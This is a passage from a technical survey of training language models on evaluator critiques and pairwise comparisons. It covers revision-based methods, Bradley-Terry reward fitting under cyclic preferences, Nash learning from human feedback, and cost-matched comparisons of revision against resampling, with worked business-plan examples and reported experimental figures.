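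If the new group is mixed, it goes into group-relative training. If all eight are now right, the scores have no spread, so the method pairs the new successes $y^+$ with the earlier failures $y^-$ and minimises a loss much like DPO's:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\tau\left[s(y^+ \mid x_1) - s(y^- \mid x_0) - \gamma\right]\right),$$

where $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are constants, $x_1$ is the problem together with the latest feedback, and $x_0$ is what the policy had to work from before that feedback. The loss makes successes more likely when the feedback is present and failures less likely when it is absent. It never directly raises the probability of a right answer without feedback.

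First attempts still improved. With no feedback at test time, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 46.3% across the eight benchmarks, compared with 39.6% after group-relative training alone. For Qwen3 4B the figures were 68.4% and 61.2%. Dropping the paired loss lowered Qwen2.5's score on MATH500 from 78.7% to 76.1%, and dropping the new answers as well lowered it to 70.8%. So most of the gain came from training on answers written with feedback. Song and colleagues found that similar training added little to first attempts.

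One possible explanation is that MulFeRL uses feedback only where the policy would otherwise learn nothing. Binary Matrix, the exception in the earlier results, was also the puzzle that the untrained model almost never solved. But the studies used different models, critics and prompts, and MulFeRL generates more answers per training step. Removing the new answers takes away both the feedback and the extra attempts, so this comparison can't show which of them helped.

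Using Qwen3 4B, Li and colleagues also varied how many feedback turns the policy could use in training. Performance rose quickly over the first few turns and then levelled off, while the time per training step kept increasing. They recommend a small to moderate number of turns.

### When no checker can say which revision is right

Every method here requires a test of whether a revision succeeded. Imitation uses the result to filter the data, self-distillation to set the coefficient, REVES to identify a recovery, and MulFeRL to detect that a whole group has failed. In mathematics and code, a program runs this test. For a contested output, the developer has to use the evaluators' combined verdict instead, so the rule for combining verdicts matters here too.

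Suppose every first draft of the business-plan review gets scores of 9, 3 and 3 from the three evaluators. One revision omits the worst findings and gets 3, 8 and 8. Another is short, kind and frank and gets 8, 7 and 7. If the reward is the average score, self-distillation gives the revision with omissions a coefficient of 6.33 − 5 = 1.33 and the frank one 7.33 − 5 = 2.33, so it reinforces both. If the reward is the lowest score, the coefficients are 0 and 4, so it reinforces only the frank one. With the same revisions and critiques, whether the policy learns to leave out bad news therefore depends on how the scores are combined, which is a separate choice from the training method.

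MulFeRL's trigger would be just as sensitive to how success is defined. On a contested prompt, nearly every group will fail and trigger feedback if an answer must satisfy all three evaluators to count as a success, but few will if two are enough. REVES would have to label a draft as wrong before training the policy to recover from it. When evaluator 1 preferred the draft, this training would teach the policy to abandon an answer that one evaluator had good reason to like.

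Contested outputs also differ because a critique can add a preference that $x_0$ doesn't contain. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so a critique only helps the policy find it. The request for a business-plan review doesn't specify a length. If evaluator 3's complaint leads to a 200-word revision and training makes that revision more likely from $x_0$, the policy has learned evaluator 3's taste and will apply it to users who wanted detail.

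Predicting the critiques seems best suited to disagreement, because the prediction loss doesn't require anyone to decide which evaluator is right. If two of three evaluators find a draft too harsh and one finds it too long, the loss is lowest when the policy predicts those objections in those proportions. But the method adds this loss to ordinary reinforcement learning, which still needs a reward. Song and colleagues list noisy and subjective feedback as a limitation and expect it to need filtering, which could easily remove the minority's objections.

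The closest evidence on subjective tasks comes from Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate people in ten tasks, such as negotiating a sale or writing what a user might say next. A judge model scored each draft and explained its faults, and the Qwen model wrote a second version from the prompt and the explanation. Their method, DITTO, applies group-relative training to drafts and second versions in one group, as if the Qwen model had written each from the original prompt alone. It also trains the second versions separately as responses to feedback. DITTO raised the average score from 0.533 to 0.726, while group-relative training without feedback raised it to 0.678.

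Sun and colleagues conclude that feedback helps most on the more subjective tasks, but their results only partly support this. Two of the largest gains were on multiple-choice tasks with a recorded right answer, and the score a judge model gave for playing literary characters fell from 0.541 to 0.512. They also evaluated many of the tasks on only 100 examples, where a difference of five points can easily be due to chance.

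One finding from Sun and colleagues' negotiation task bears more directly on contested outputs. The judge commented on several dimensions, including whether the policy kept a secret it had been told to keep, which the single reward did not directly target. Ordinary group-relative training made the policy worse at keeping secrets, while DITTO largely preserved this ability. Training on critiques may likewise stop the policy from neglecting a concern that the combined score barely reflects, such as evaluator 1's insistence that the findings stay in. However, all the comments came from one judge model. Neither Sun and colleagues nor the studies of SCoRe, text feedback, REVES and MulFeRL tested what happens when critiques contradict one another.

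## Comparing independent attempts

In the comparison protocol, the policy never reads the critiques, so the developer has to deal with any conflict between the evaluators, whose verdicts may not fit any single ranking. What the policy learns depends on which attempts the evaluators compare, whether they judge them together or separately, and what model the developer fits to their choices.

### Collecting the comparisons

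1. Sample the attempts separately, each from the original prompt alone and with the same settings. Replace near-duplicates, because comparing them gives little information.
2. Remove anything that reveals where an attempt came from, such as a model's name or an earlier score, and label the attempts at random.
3. Show each evaluator two attempts side by side. The evaluator picks one or calls a tie.
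4. Show the same two attempts again in the opposite order. People may remember their first answer, so put other pairs in between.
5. Record each evaluator's verdicts separately, with a reason for each.
6. Convert the verdicts. For DPO, the winner of a pair becomes the preferred output. For group-relative reinforcement learning, an attempt's reward can be the share of its comparisons that it won, with a tie counting as half a win.

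Some model evaluators often choose differently when the order of the answers is reversed. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had GPT-3.5 compare answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed. Ties made up 47% of the results. A developer should record such changes separately from real ties, because a choice that follows position is not a judgment of the answers.

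Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, tested a more elaborate way to convert comparisons into rewards. They trained Qwen3 models to fix software bugs, with a reward of 1 if the fix passed its tests and 0 otherwise. To give group-relative training a signal even when every attempt at a bug failed, they had each model compare its own failed attempts in pairs and mark each preference as slight, clear or strong. They combined these preferences into one score per attempt, set scores near the average to zero, and turned the rest into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, so a failed attempt could never earn as much as a successful one.

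After 400 training steps, the 14-billion-parameter model fixed 34.7% of bugs on a standard benchmark, against 32.1% without the comparisons. In a shorter run, the comparisons raised the figure from 31.0% to 33.2%, while random bonuses of the same size left it at 30.9%, so the gain came from the verdicts. However, the model saw a correct fix while judging, and the tests limited the damage from its mistakes. When evaluators disagree about an output, there is usually no known correct answer to consult and no test to limit the damage from a wrong verdict.

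### The cost of comparing every pair

With $n$ attempts there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Eight attempts make 28 pairs, and three evaluators who see each pair in both orders give 168 verdicts for a single prompt.

A Swiss schedule, which chess tournaments use, reduces the number of comparisons by matching attempts that have done about equally well so far. Wu and colleagues compare every pair when there are fewer than five attempts and use a Swiss schedule for larger groups. Comparing each of the other attempts only with a single reference attempt takes even fewer comparisons. The table counts each pair once and uses Wu and colleagues' formula for the number of Swiss rounds.

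| Attempts | Every pair | Swiss schedule | One reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | 20 | 7 |
| 16 | 120 | 48 | 15 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 256 | 63 |

With a single reference, the reward for an attempt is the share of evaluators who prefer it to the reference. If the reference is very weak, every other attempt wins and they all get the same score. When preferences form a cycle, as they do in the business-plan example, the choice of reference also determines which attempt training favours. With X as the reference, Y wins and Z loses, so training favours Y. With Y as the reference it favours Z, and with Z it favours X.

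Swiss schedules have a milder version of this problem, because they depend on the assumption that attempts lie on one scale of quality. That assumption is reasonable for code. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a model choose among 16 of its own solutions to programming problems using 48 comparisons. The chosen solution was right 76.3% of the time with a Swiss schedule and 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of only five problems out of 131. For contested prompts, it is probably better to draw about four attempts and compare all six pairs.

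### Side by side or one at a time

Evaluators can also score each attempt on its own, which takes only $n$ judgments. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues tested whether ratings and pairwise comparisons give the same preferences. They collected human ratings from 1 to 7 and human pairwise comparisons for the same answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, then checked whether the higher-rated answer also won the comparison.

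The two formats agreed on only 40.6% of 500 pairs, and the paper's summary describes the rest as significant disagreement. In most of those cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. Some disagreement would be expected even within one format, since individual annotators matched the majority of three others on only about 63% of comparisons. But annotators also seem to apply different standards in each format. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the answers separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

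The format also affected how successful training appeared. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results side by side, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate against a fixed competitor by 11.2 percentage points, and the model trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people rated each answer separately, the gains were about 4 points for the model trained on comparisons and about 5 for the model trained on ratings. So a developer who tests in the same format as the training data will probably overestimate the benefit.

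Later experiments on tasks with right answers mostly favour comparison. Singh and colleagues had models judge 16 of their own solutions, either scoring each from 1 to 10 or scoring two at a time. On one set of programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B chose a correct solution 73.3% of the time when it scored pairs and 66.1% when it scored solutions separately. Scoring pairs also did better when both methods used the same number of model calls. One reason is that too many solutions get top marks when scored separately. On one problem, the judge gave 12 of 16 solutions full marks, although only four were right, and chose one that was too slow to pass. Comparing solutions in pairs revealed the faster method.

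Singh and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve problems and judge solutions at the same time. When the model was trained to judge pairs of solutions, its first answer was right 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more often than when it was trained only to solve problems. It also beat a version trained to judge each solution separately, by about six points on one benchmark. The experiment shows that learning to compare solutions can improve a policy, but it didn't test comparisons as the reward for answers, because program tests determined that reward in every version.

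In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used comparisons as the reward and extended them from pairs to larger groups of answers. They trained a judge model on the policy's own answers and rewarded the policy according to the judge's comparative verdicts. They report better results than with a conventional reward model or a rule-based checker, including on instruction-following tasks with no checkable answer. Unlike a conventional reward model, their judge also generates reasoning before its verdict, so the advantage may come from the reasoning rather than the comparisons.

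### When differences carry more information than scores

A developer who already has numerical scores can still train a reward model on the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, worked out when this helps. They assume that the true reward has two parts,

$$r(x, y) = f(x, y) + b(x),$$

where $f$ depends on the answer and $b$ is a shift that affects every answer to a prompt equally. For example, an evaluator may score two reviews of an easy business plan 9 and 7, and two reviews of a difficult one 4 and 2. A model trained on the scores must explain why the second plan's reviews score five points lower. A model trained on the differences sees a gap of 2 in both cases, because $b(x)$ cancels.

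Taking differences cancels the shift between prompts, but it also adds noise. If the errors in two scores are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the scores has variance $2\sigma^2$. Pairs also provide little information if a prompt's answers are nearly all alike. Lee and colleagues prove that, for reward models that are linear in known features, neither training on scores nor training on differences is always better. In simulations, training on scores did better when there was no shift between prompts and contrasting answers were rare, but training on differences became the better method as the shift grew.

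They also tested both methods on answers from a small Llama model, using three existing reward models to score them. Training on differences led to significantly better choices for all three reward models once there were at least 64 scored answers per prompt, but few developers collect that many. The theory covers numerical scores and squared errors, so it doesn't directly apply to evaluators who only pick a winner.

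When some evaluators are harsher than others, it helps to have one person judge both answers in a pair, because the effect of that person's harshness cancels out in the difference between the scores. If a harsh evaluator scores X and a generous one scores Y, the difference partly reflects how harshly each evaluator scores.

### What a preferred answer may lack

A side-by-side verdict combines everything the evaluator noticed into one choice. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, examined how this affects safety in medicine. More than 700 clinicians compared answers from 13 models and also rated the answers on criteria such as harmlessness. In the 5,162 comparisons where the same clinician had rated both answers for harmlessness, the preferred answer was rated higher in 54%, the same in 42% and lower in 4%.

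So clinicians rarely preferred an answer they considered more harmful, and these figures don't fully support the paper's title. Some of the equal ratings must also come from pairs where both answers were safe. But the preference label alone can't show whether safety affected the choice. An answer's length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than its accuracy and harmlessness did.

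The ranking of models was also a poor guide to safety. Clinicians' preferences placed GPT-OSS-120B first, although 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings indicated a real problem, compared with 7.2% for second-placed Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered different cases, so the gap may partly reflect harder cases for GPT-OSS-120B. Evaluators should therefore be asked about serious faults separately. For example, someone comparing two reviews of a business plan should say which is better and also whether either leaves out something the user needs to know.

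### The Bradley-Terry model with mixed evaluators

Under the Bradley-Terry model, which most reward models use, answer $i$ beats answer $j$ with probability $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are their rewards. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of evaluators who prefer $i$ to $j$. If every pair comes up equally often, setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives, for each answer $i$,

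$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}.$$

The model therefore reproduces each answer's average win rate, and the answer with the highest average gets the highest reward. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this ranks the answers in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking.

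Suppose the three business-plan evaluators stand for groups of different sizes. The candour group (X, Z, Y) makes up 40% of people, the warmth group (Y, X, Z) 35% and the brevity group (Z, Y, X) 25%. The candour and warmth groups both prefer X to Z, so X beats Z by 75 to 25. Z beats Y by 65 to 35, and Y beats X by 60 to 40.

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first answer | Bradley-Terry prediction |
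|---|---|---|
| X against Z | 75% | 58% |
| Z against Y | 65% | 48% |
| Y against X | 60% | 43% |

The average win rates are (0.40 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.575 for X, 0.475 for Y and 0.45 for Z. The fitted rewards are about 0.20, −0.07 and −0.13, so the model predicts the wrong winner in two of the three comparisons. More data wouldn't help, because to represent the cycle the model would have to give X a higher reward than Z, Z a higher reward than Y, and Y a higher reward than X, which is impossible.

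If the policy maximises this reward with no penalty for drift, it always writes X, even though 60% of people prefer Y. With a penalty, it sometimes writes Y or Z, but the order of the answers stays the same. If the starting model writes the three answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy writes X 91% of the time, Y 6% and Z 3%.

Choosing X is defensible, since only the brevity group ranks it last, while the largest group ranks Y last. People who study voting have long disagreed about whether broad acceptability should count for more than winning head to head. But a developer who fits a Bradley-Terry model takes a side in this dispute, probably without meaning to.

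The winner can also change while the evaluators' preferences stay the same. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the fitted rewards depend on which answers the policy wrote. Suppose it writes X and Y 45% of the time each and Z 10%. Of every 55 comparisons between X and a different answer, 45 are now with Y, so X's win rate falls to 46%, while Y's rises to 55%. Y now gets the highest reward, with the same evaluators and the same model.

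Evaluators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the brevity group pretends to prefer Y to Z, Y's average win rate rises to 0.60 and Y overtakes X, the answer that group likes least.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model. It reads two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first, so it can represent a cycle. They then look for the policy

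$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that an answer from $\pi$ beats an answer from $\pi'$. This is a game in which two players each choose a policy and an evaluator compares one answer from each. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Because the game treats the players alike, the best policy wins at least half the time against every rival.

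In the business-plan example, no single answer achieves that, because each loses to one of the others. Let the policy write X, Y and Z with probabilities $x$, $y$ and $z$. A rival who always writes X wins with probability $0.5x + 0.40y + 0.75z$. If the policy uses all three answers, every rival who sticks to one answer must win exactly half the time. Subtracting one half from each rival's win rate gives

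$$\begin{aligned}
\text{always X:} \quad & -0.10y + 0.25z = 0 \\
\text{always Y:} \quad & \phantom{-}0.10x - 0.15z = 0 \\
\text{always Z:} \quad & -0.25x + 0.15y = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

So $y = 2.5z$ and $x = 1.5z$. Since the probabilities sum to 1, $z = 0.2$. The policy writes X 30% of the time, Y 50% and Z 20%.

In a cycle of three, each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. Y gets half because X beats Z by a wide margin, which doesn't depend on what people think of Y. Suppose 5% of people, all from the brevity group, move Y from second place to last. Y now beats X by only 55 to 45, and the solution becomes X 33%, Y 56% and Z 11%, so the policy writes Y more often even though Y has lost support. Kim, Zhang and colleagues list this failure, which voting theorists call a lack of monotonicity, among the drawbacks of the Nash solution.

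For language models, Munos and colleagues add a penalty for drifting from the initial model and prove that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium. Each training step works as follows:

1. The current policy writes an answer $y$.
2. A blend of the current policy and the initial model $\mu$ writes a rival answer $y'$.
3. The preference model estimates the probability that $y$ beats $y'$.
4. The update multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ by $P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty.

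Each attempt needs only one comparison, as with a fixed reference, but the rival changes as the policy does. If the policy starts writing mostly Y, Z begins to win and training moves the policy away from Y. Ordinary training of a policy against a copy of itself can continue in this cycle indefinitely. Munos and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, blending in the initial model makes the policy settle at the equilibrium.

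The researchers tested the method on summaries, with another language model as the judge. The judge preferred the best version to a policy trained on a conventional reward model 59.8% of the time. It preferred a policy trained only to beat the fixed initial model just 14.8% of the time, which suggests that training against a fixed model works poorly. The researchers didn't tune each method separately and warn that the test can't show which method is better. The test also didn't measure whether preferences formed cycles, so it gives no evidence about contested prompts.

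### Should a policy answer at random?

The case for the 30–50–20 policy is that no alternative beats it in a majority vote and that no group always gets the answer it likes least. A policy that always wrote X would give the brevity group its last choice every time.

But these shares don't match the sizes of the groups. The candour group is the largest, and it gets its last choice, Y, half the time. If users divide like the evaluators, always writing X gives 40% of them their favourite answer and 25% their least favourite. Under the Nash policy, both figures are 34.5%.

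Nash learning doesn't protect minorities in general either. It randomises only when preferences cycle or tie. Kim, Zhang and colleagues note that if 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the Nash policy always gives that answer, as would a policy trained on a reward model. They propose matching the policy more closely to the share of people who rank each answer first. Anyone who ranks X first also prefers X in every pair that includes it, so pairwise data set an upper limit on each share. Only 40% prefer X to Y here, so at most 40% can rank X first. The limits for Y and Z are 35% and 25%. The three limits sum to exactly 100%, so each share must equal its limit. Pairwise comparisons often don't determine the shares, which is another reason to keep each evaluator's own ranking.

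Proportional shares would be fairer to the groups, but the policy's choice of response still wouldn't depend on who is asking. Two founders with the same failing business could get different reviews, one frank about why the plan will fail and the other mostly encouraging. A founder who dislikes the frank review could ask again until they get a kinder one. If the disagreement came from an evaluator's mistake, randomising would also mean deliberately giving some users the wrong answer.

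Answering at random makes most sense when the differences are a matter of taste, every answer is acceptable, and the developer can't find out what the user wants. The tone of a short story may be such a case. For the business plan, it would be better to ask whether the user wants a blunt or a gentle review, and to include the serious findings either way.

The cycle may also disappear if the policy can write a review that a majority prefers to each of X, Y and Z, such as one that is short, kind and frank. Without a drift penalty, the Nash solution is then to write that review every time.

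## Which protocol works better under matched conditions

A fair test of the two protocols would start from the same policy and prompts, use the same evaluators and budget, and compare the first attempts of the two trained policies. A few experiments come close, but each also varies something other than the protocol.

### Rewrites against pairs of samples

The closest match is *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers to difficult questions about documents such as news articles and restaurant reviews. Four annotators read the answers in pairs, said which was better, and marked the passages they liked or disliked in each, with reasons. Llama then rewrote each answer with one annotator's feedback in its prompt, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right. The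 277 answers produced 1,303 revision steps, one for each disliked passage.

The researchers turned these records into preference pairs in several ways, trained a model on each set, and had people compare the models' answers to 40 new prompts. The table gives the results as Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
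|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Full rewrites, imitated | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two separate answers, ranked | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Answer and its first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Answer and its full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Adjacent steps, sampled down | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Adjacent steps, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

With human judges, training on adjacent steps beat training on ranked pairs by 169 points, which means it won about 73% of comparisons. The lead was still 155 points when both methods had 277 pairs, so the number of pairs explains little of it. Marking passages took annotators little extra time. They spent 455 seconds per pair of answers when they marked passages and 419 seconds when they only ranked, probably because reading two long answers took most of the time either way.

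The method's lead over ranked pairs was barely significant with human judges but much clearer with the GPT-4 judge. Its 22-point lead over full rewrites was not significant, although the paper's abstract says the method beats them too.

The models' training also differed. Those that learned from rewritten pairs first imitated the full rewrites, then used a variant of DPO that lowers the likelihood of both outputs in a pair, but lowers it more for the worse one. Ordinary DPO could make training collapse on adjacent steps. The model that learned from ranked pairs had no rewrites to imitate and used ordinary DPO. CH-Wang and colleagues picked the loss that worked best for each method on separate validation data, so ordinary DPO didn't put the ranked pairs at a disadvantage. Imitation alone didn't raise the score, but it may have made the later training more effective. The study didn't test this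 possibility.

### A stronger reviser or a smaller change

An earlier method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), also trained on revised pairs. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B answer 32,000 prompts and GPT-4 Turbo revise each answer with as few changes as possible. For comparison, they sampled two answers per prompt from Llama and had GPT-4 Turbo pick the better one. They reasoned that two separate answers differ in many irrelevant ways, which the model might learn by mistake, whereas a lightly revised answer differs from the original mainly in what makes it better.

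In CLAIR, however, the preferred answer also comes from a stronger model. To separate the two effects, the researchers added a control in which the preferred answer was one GPT-4 Turbo wrote without seeing Llama's. They trained with several objectives, including DPO and APO-zero. DPO only widens the gap between the two answers' likelihoods, and may lower both. APO-zero explicitly raises the preferred answer's likelihood and lowers the other's.

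The table shows the points gained on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

| Preferred answer | June 2024, DPO | June 2024, APO-zero | August 2024, DPO | August 2024, APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two Llama answers | 4.00 | 4.65 | 5.20 | 5.35 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer | 0.55 | 7.65 | 5.05 | 5.95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's separate answer | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

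Revised pairs did best with APO-zero, but judged samples did better with ordinary DPO. Judged samples also led on AlpacaEval, which uses a model to compare answers and adjusts for length. Their best gain was 7.63 points, against 5.08 for revised pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give MixEval-Hard more weight because it has known answers. Each figure in the table is the best of 18 checkpoints from one training run, which favours runs whose scores vary a lot. Averaged over checkpoints, gains on the June version of MixEval-Hard were 2.93 points for the best run on revised pairs and 1.60 for the best run on judged samples.

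GPT-4 Turbo's separate answers lowered the scores under both objectives, so a stronger writer isn't enough. The researchers conclude that the small contrast between an answer and its revision is a major cause of the improvement. This fits the comparison between GPT-4 Turbo's revisions and its separate answers, since token overlap within pairs was 43% with revision and 24% when it wrote separately. But it explains less of revision's lead over judged samples, because two answers from Llama overlapped by 39%, almost as much as revised pairs. The main difference between revised pairs and judged samples was probably which model wrote the preferred answer.

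*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the stronger reviser mattered. The researchers used a reward model to grade answers, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs with chosen levels of quality. Using better preferred answers, with about the same quality gap between the two outputs, raised the AlpacaEval score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the preferred answers fixed raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The experiment doesn't test the value of minimal edits, because the gap is in quality rather than wording. But it does suggest that when a stronger reviser produces better pairs, much of the gain comes from the better text.

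The revision protocol usually has a model revise its own answers, but CLAIR had no arm in which Llama did this. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, the policy rewrote its own answers after people told it what was wrong, so their result is better evidence that revision itself can produce more useful pairs.

### Comparisons that replace training examples

A developer can also train on comparisons without forming preference pairs. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, use comparisons to correct a dataset of example answers. Each round of iterative label refinement (ILR) works as follows:

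1. Split the dataset in half and fine-tune one model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it didn't train on.
3. Ask an evaluator to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Put the winning new answers into the dataset, starting with those the evaluator was most confident about, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on the updated dataset.

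The model that writes the new answer never sees the old one, so this is a comparison of independent attempts. Neither ILR nor the DPO baseline uses critiques.

Suppose 60% of the existing answers and 70% of the new ones are right, with independent errors. The new answer is right and the old one wrong in 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of cases, and the reverse holds in 18%. An evaluator who picks the right answer in 75% of these cases makes 21% of the dataset better and 4.5% worse. Without the limit on replacements, accuracy rises from 60% to 76.5%, compared with 70% if the developer accepted every new answer.

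The researchers simulated unreliable supervision by using small models to write the example answers and compare answers for larger models. They did this in four settings, covering mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. ILR improved the fine-tuned model in all four, while DPO improved it little or not at all and sometimes made it worse. Replacing answers without comparing them made the model worse, so even unreliable comparisons were useful.

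Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. A weak penalty lets the policy learn the evaluator's mistakes, while a strong one keeps it from moving far enough to unlearn the mistakes in the example answers. ILR avoids this problem by retraining from the pretrained model each time. DPO did work when the comparisons were reliable, and the researchers consider ILR unnecessary when both the comparisons and the example answers are reliable.

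A repeat of the experiment used people who had one to two minutes to write each answer and up to a minute for each comparison. ILR again improved the model more than DPO over two rounds. One worker described a random forest, a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and an evaluator replaced that answer with a correct one. The results looked most like those of the simulations with reliable comparisons, which suggests that people compared these answers fairly well even in a hurry.

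### What counts as equal cost

Researchers can match the protocols more closely at inference, because the same model can answer the same questions with either one. They still have to decide what counts as an equal budget.

Suppose a prompt has $P$ tokens, each attempt has $A$ and each critique has $C$. Then $n$ independent attempts require the model to write $nA$ tokens and read $nP$. If the policy revises with the full record in view, $n$ attempts and the critiques between them require

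$$nA + (n-1)C \quad \text{written and} \quad nP + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}(A + C) \quad \text{read},$$

before counting what the critic reads. With 500 tokens in the prompt, 600 in an attempt and 200 in a critique, four independent attempts take 2,400 written tokens and 2,000 read. Three revision rounds, which also give four attempts, take 3,000 written and 6,800 read. The developer could have had five independent attempts for the same amount of writing, and could have drawn them all at once instead of waiting for each round to finish.

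In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that a model trained to revise its answers to mathematics problems did slightly better by revising in sequence than by sampling the same number of answers in parallel. Two studies from July 2026 tested small models without this training, and neither found an advantage for revision.

The first study, *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of 150 mathematics problems. For each method, Mirzaei counted every token the model wrote, including critiques, and asked how accurate the model would have been if it had spent the same number of tokens on independent attempts and kept the most frequent answer. The table gives the results for the largest model on MATH-500.

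| Method | Accuracy | Tokens written | Repeated sampling at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 66.7% | 543 | 67.9% |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | 66.7% | 2,627 | 73.0% |
| Reflect and retry, three rounds | 63.3% | 3,206 | 73.5% |
| Model picks the best of eight | 71.3% | 4,335 | 73.7% |

Three rounds of self-criticism used nearly five times as many tokens as a single attempt and left accuracy unchanged. None of the 36 comparisons across all models and methods showed a significant improvement over repeated sampling. Ten showed significantly worse results, and in all ten the model inspected its own output. Only two of the ten remained significant after correcting for all 36 tests, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one result.

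Comparing attempts didn't work well either when the policy judged its own attempts. The 3-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each MATH-500 problem and chose one. Its choices were right 52.0% of the time, while the most frequent answer among the same eight was right 69.3% of the time. The gap shrank to 1.3 points for the largest model and was no longer significant.

Mirzaei notes that counting only the tokens a model writes favours methods with critiques, which also read more tokens. When the tokens read were included, the smallest model's shortfall on grade-school problems when choosing the best of eight rose from 7.7 to 9.1 points. However, testing on mathematics puts self-criticism at a disadvantage, because repeated sampling is strong where identical answers can be counted. Nobody can take a majority vote over three different reviews of a business plan. Mirzaei accepts that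 self-criticism may well win on open-ended tasks, where the alternative could be to pick an attempt arbitrarily.

### Placebo feedback

The other July study, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), tested whether feedback helps small models fix their code. Developers often compare a model that retries with feedback to one that gets a single attempt, but retrying alone would raise the success rate. Verma therefore added a placebo condition, in which the model was told only that its program was wrong. Qwen2.5-Coder models tried to solve 378 programming tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. The table shows the share of tasks they solved.

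| What the model saw when it retried | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Only the original task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and the placebo | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Test feedback seems to help the smallest model, which scored 12.2 points higher with it than with no retry, but the model scored another 6.1 points higher with a fresh attempt. The test output was no better than the placebo for the smallest model, and its small advantages for the other two weren't significant. This is surprising because the output included failing inputs from the same tests that determined success. The models also wrote 1.1 to 2 times as many tokens with test feedback as with a fresh attempt, and 2.5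 to 5.5 times as many when they diagnosed the failure first.

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to an earlier attempt. When the prompt included the previous program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when the prompt left it out. Adding solved programs from other tasks to the prompt made no significant difference, so longer prompts probably weren't the cause.

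Seeing a failed program hurt better models less. Across six configurations from two model families, the loss fell from 13.8 points for a model that initially solved 20% of tasks to 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. This fits anchoring, because a better model's failed program is usually closer to a solution. Six configurations are too few to establish a general rule. The largest model had only 7 billion parameters, so the penalty may well disappear in current frontier models, though that alone wouldn't make feedback useful to them.

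### Is it the feedback or the second try?

When one model revises another's draft, the result may improve simply because the second model is better at the task. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separate this effect by measuring accuracy in four conditions:

- $a_{\text{draft}}$: the first model answers alone.
- $a_{\text{revise}}$: the second model revises the first model's answer.
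- $a_{\text{fresh}}$: the second model answers without seeing a draft.
- $a_{\text{empty}}$: the second model revises a draft that has the right format but no content.

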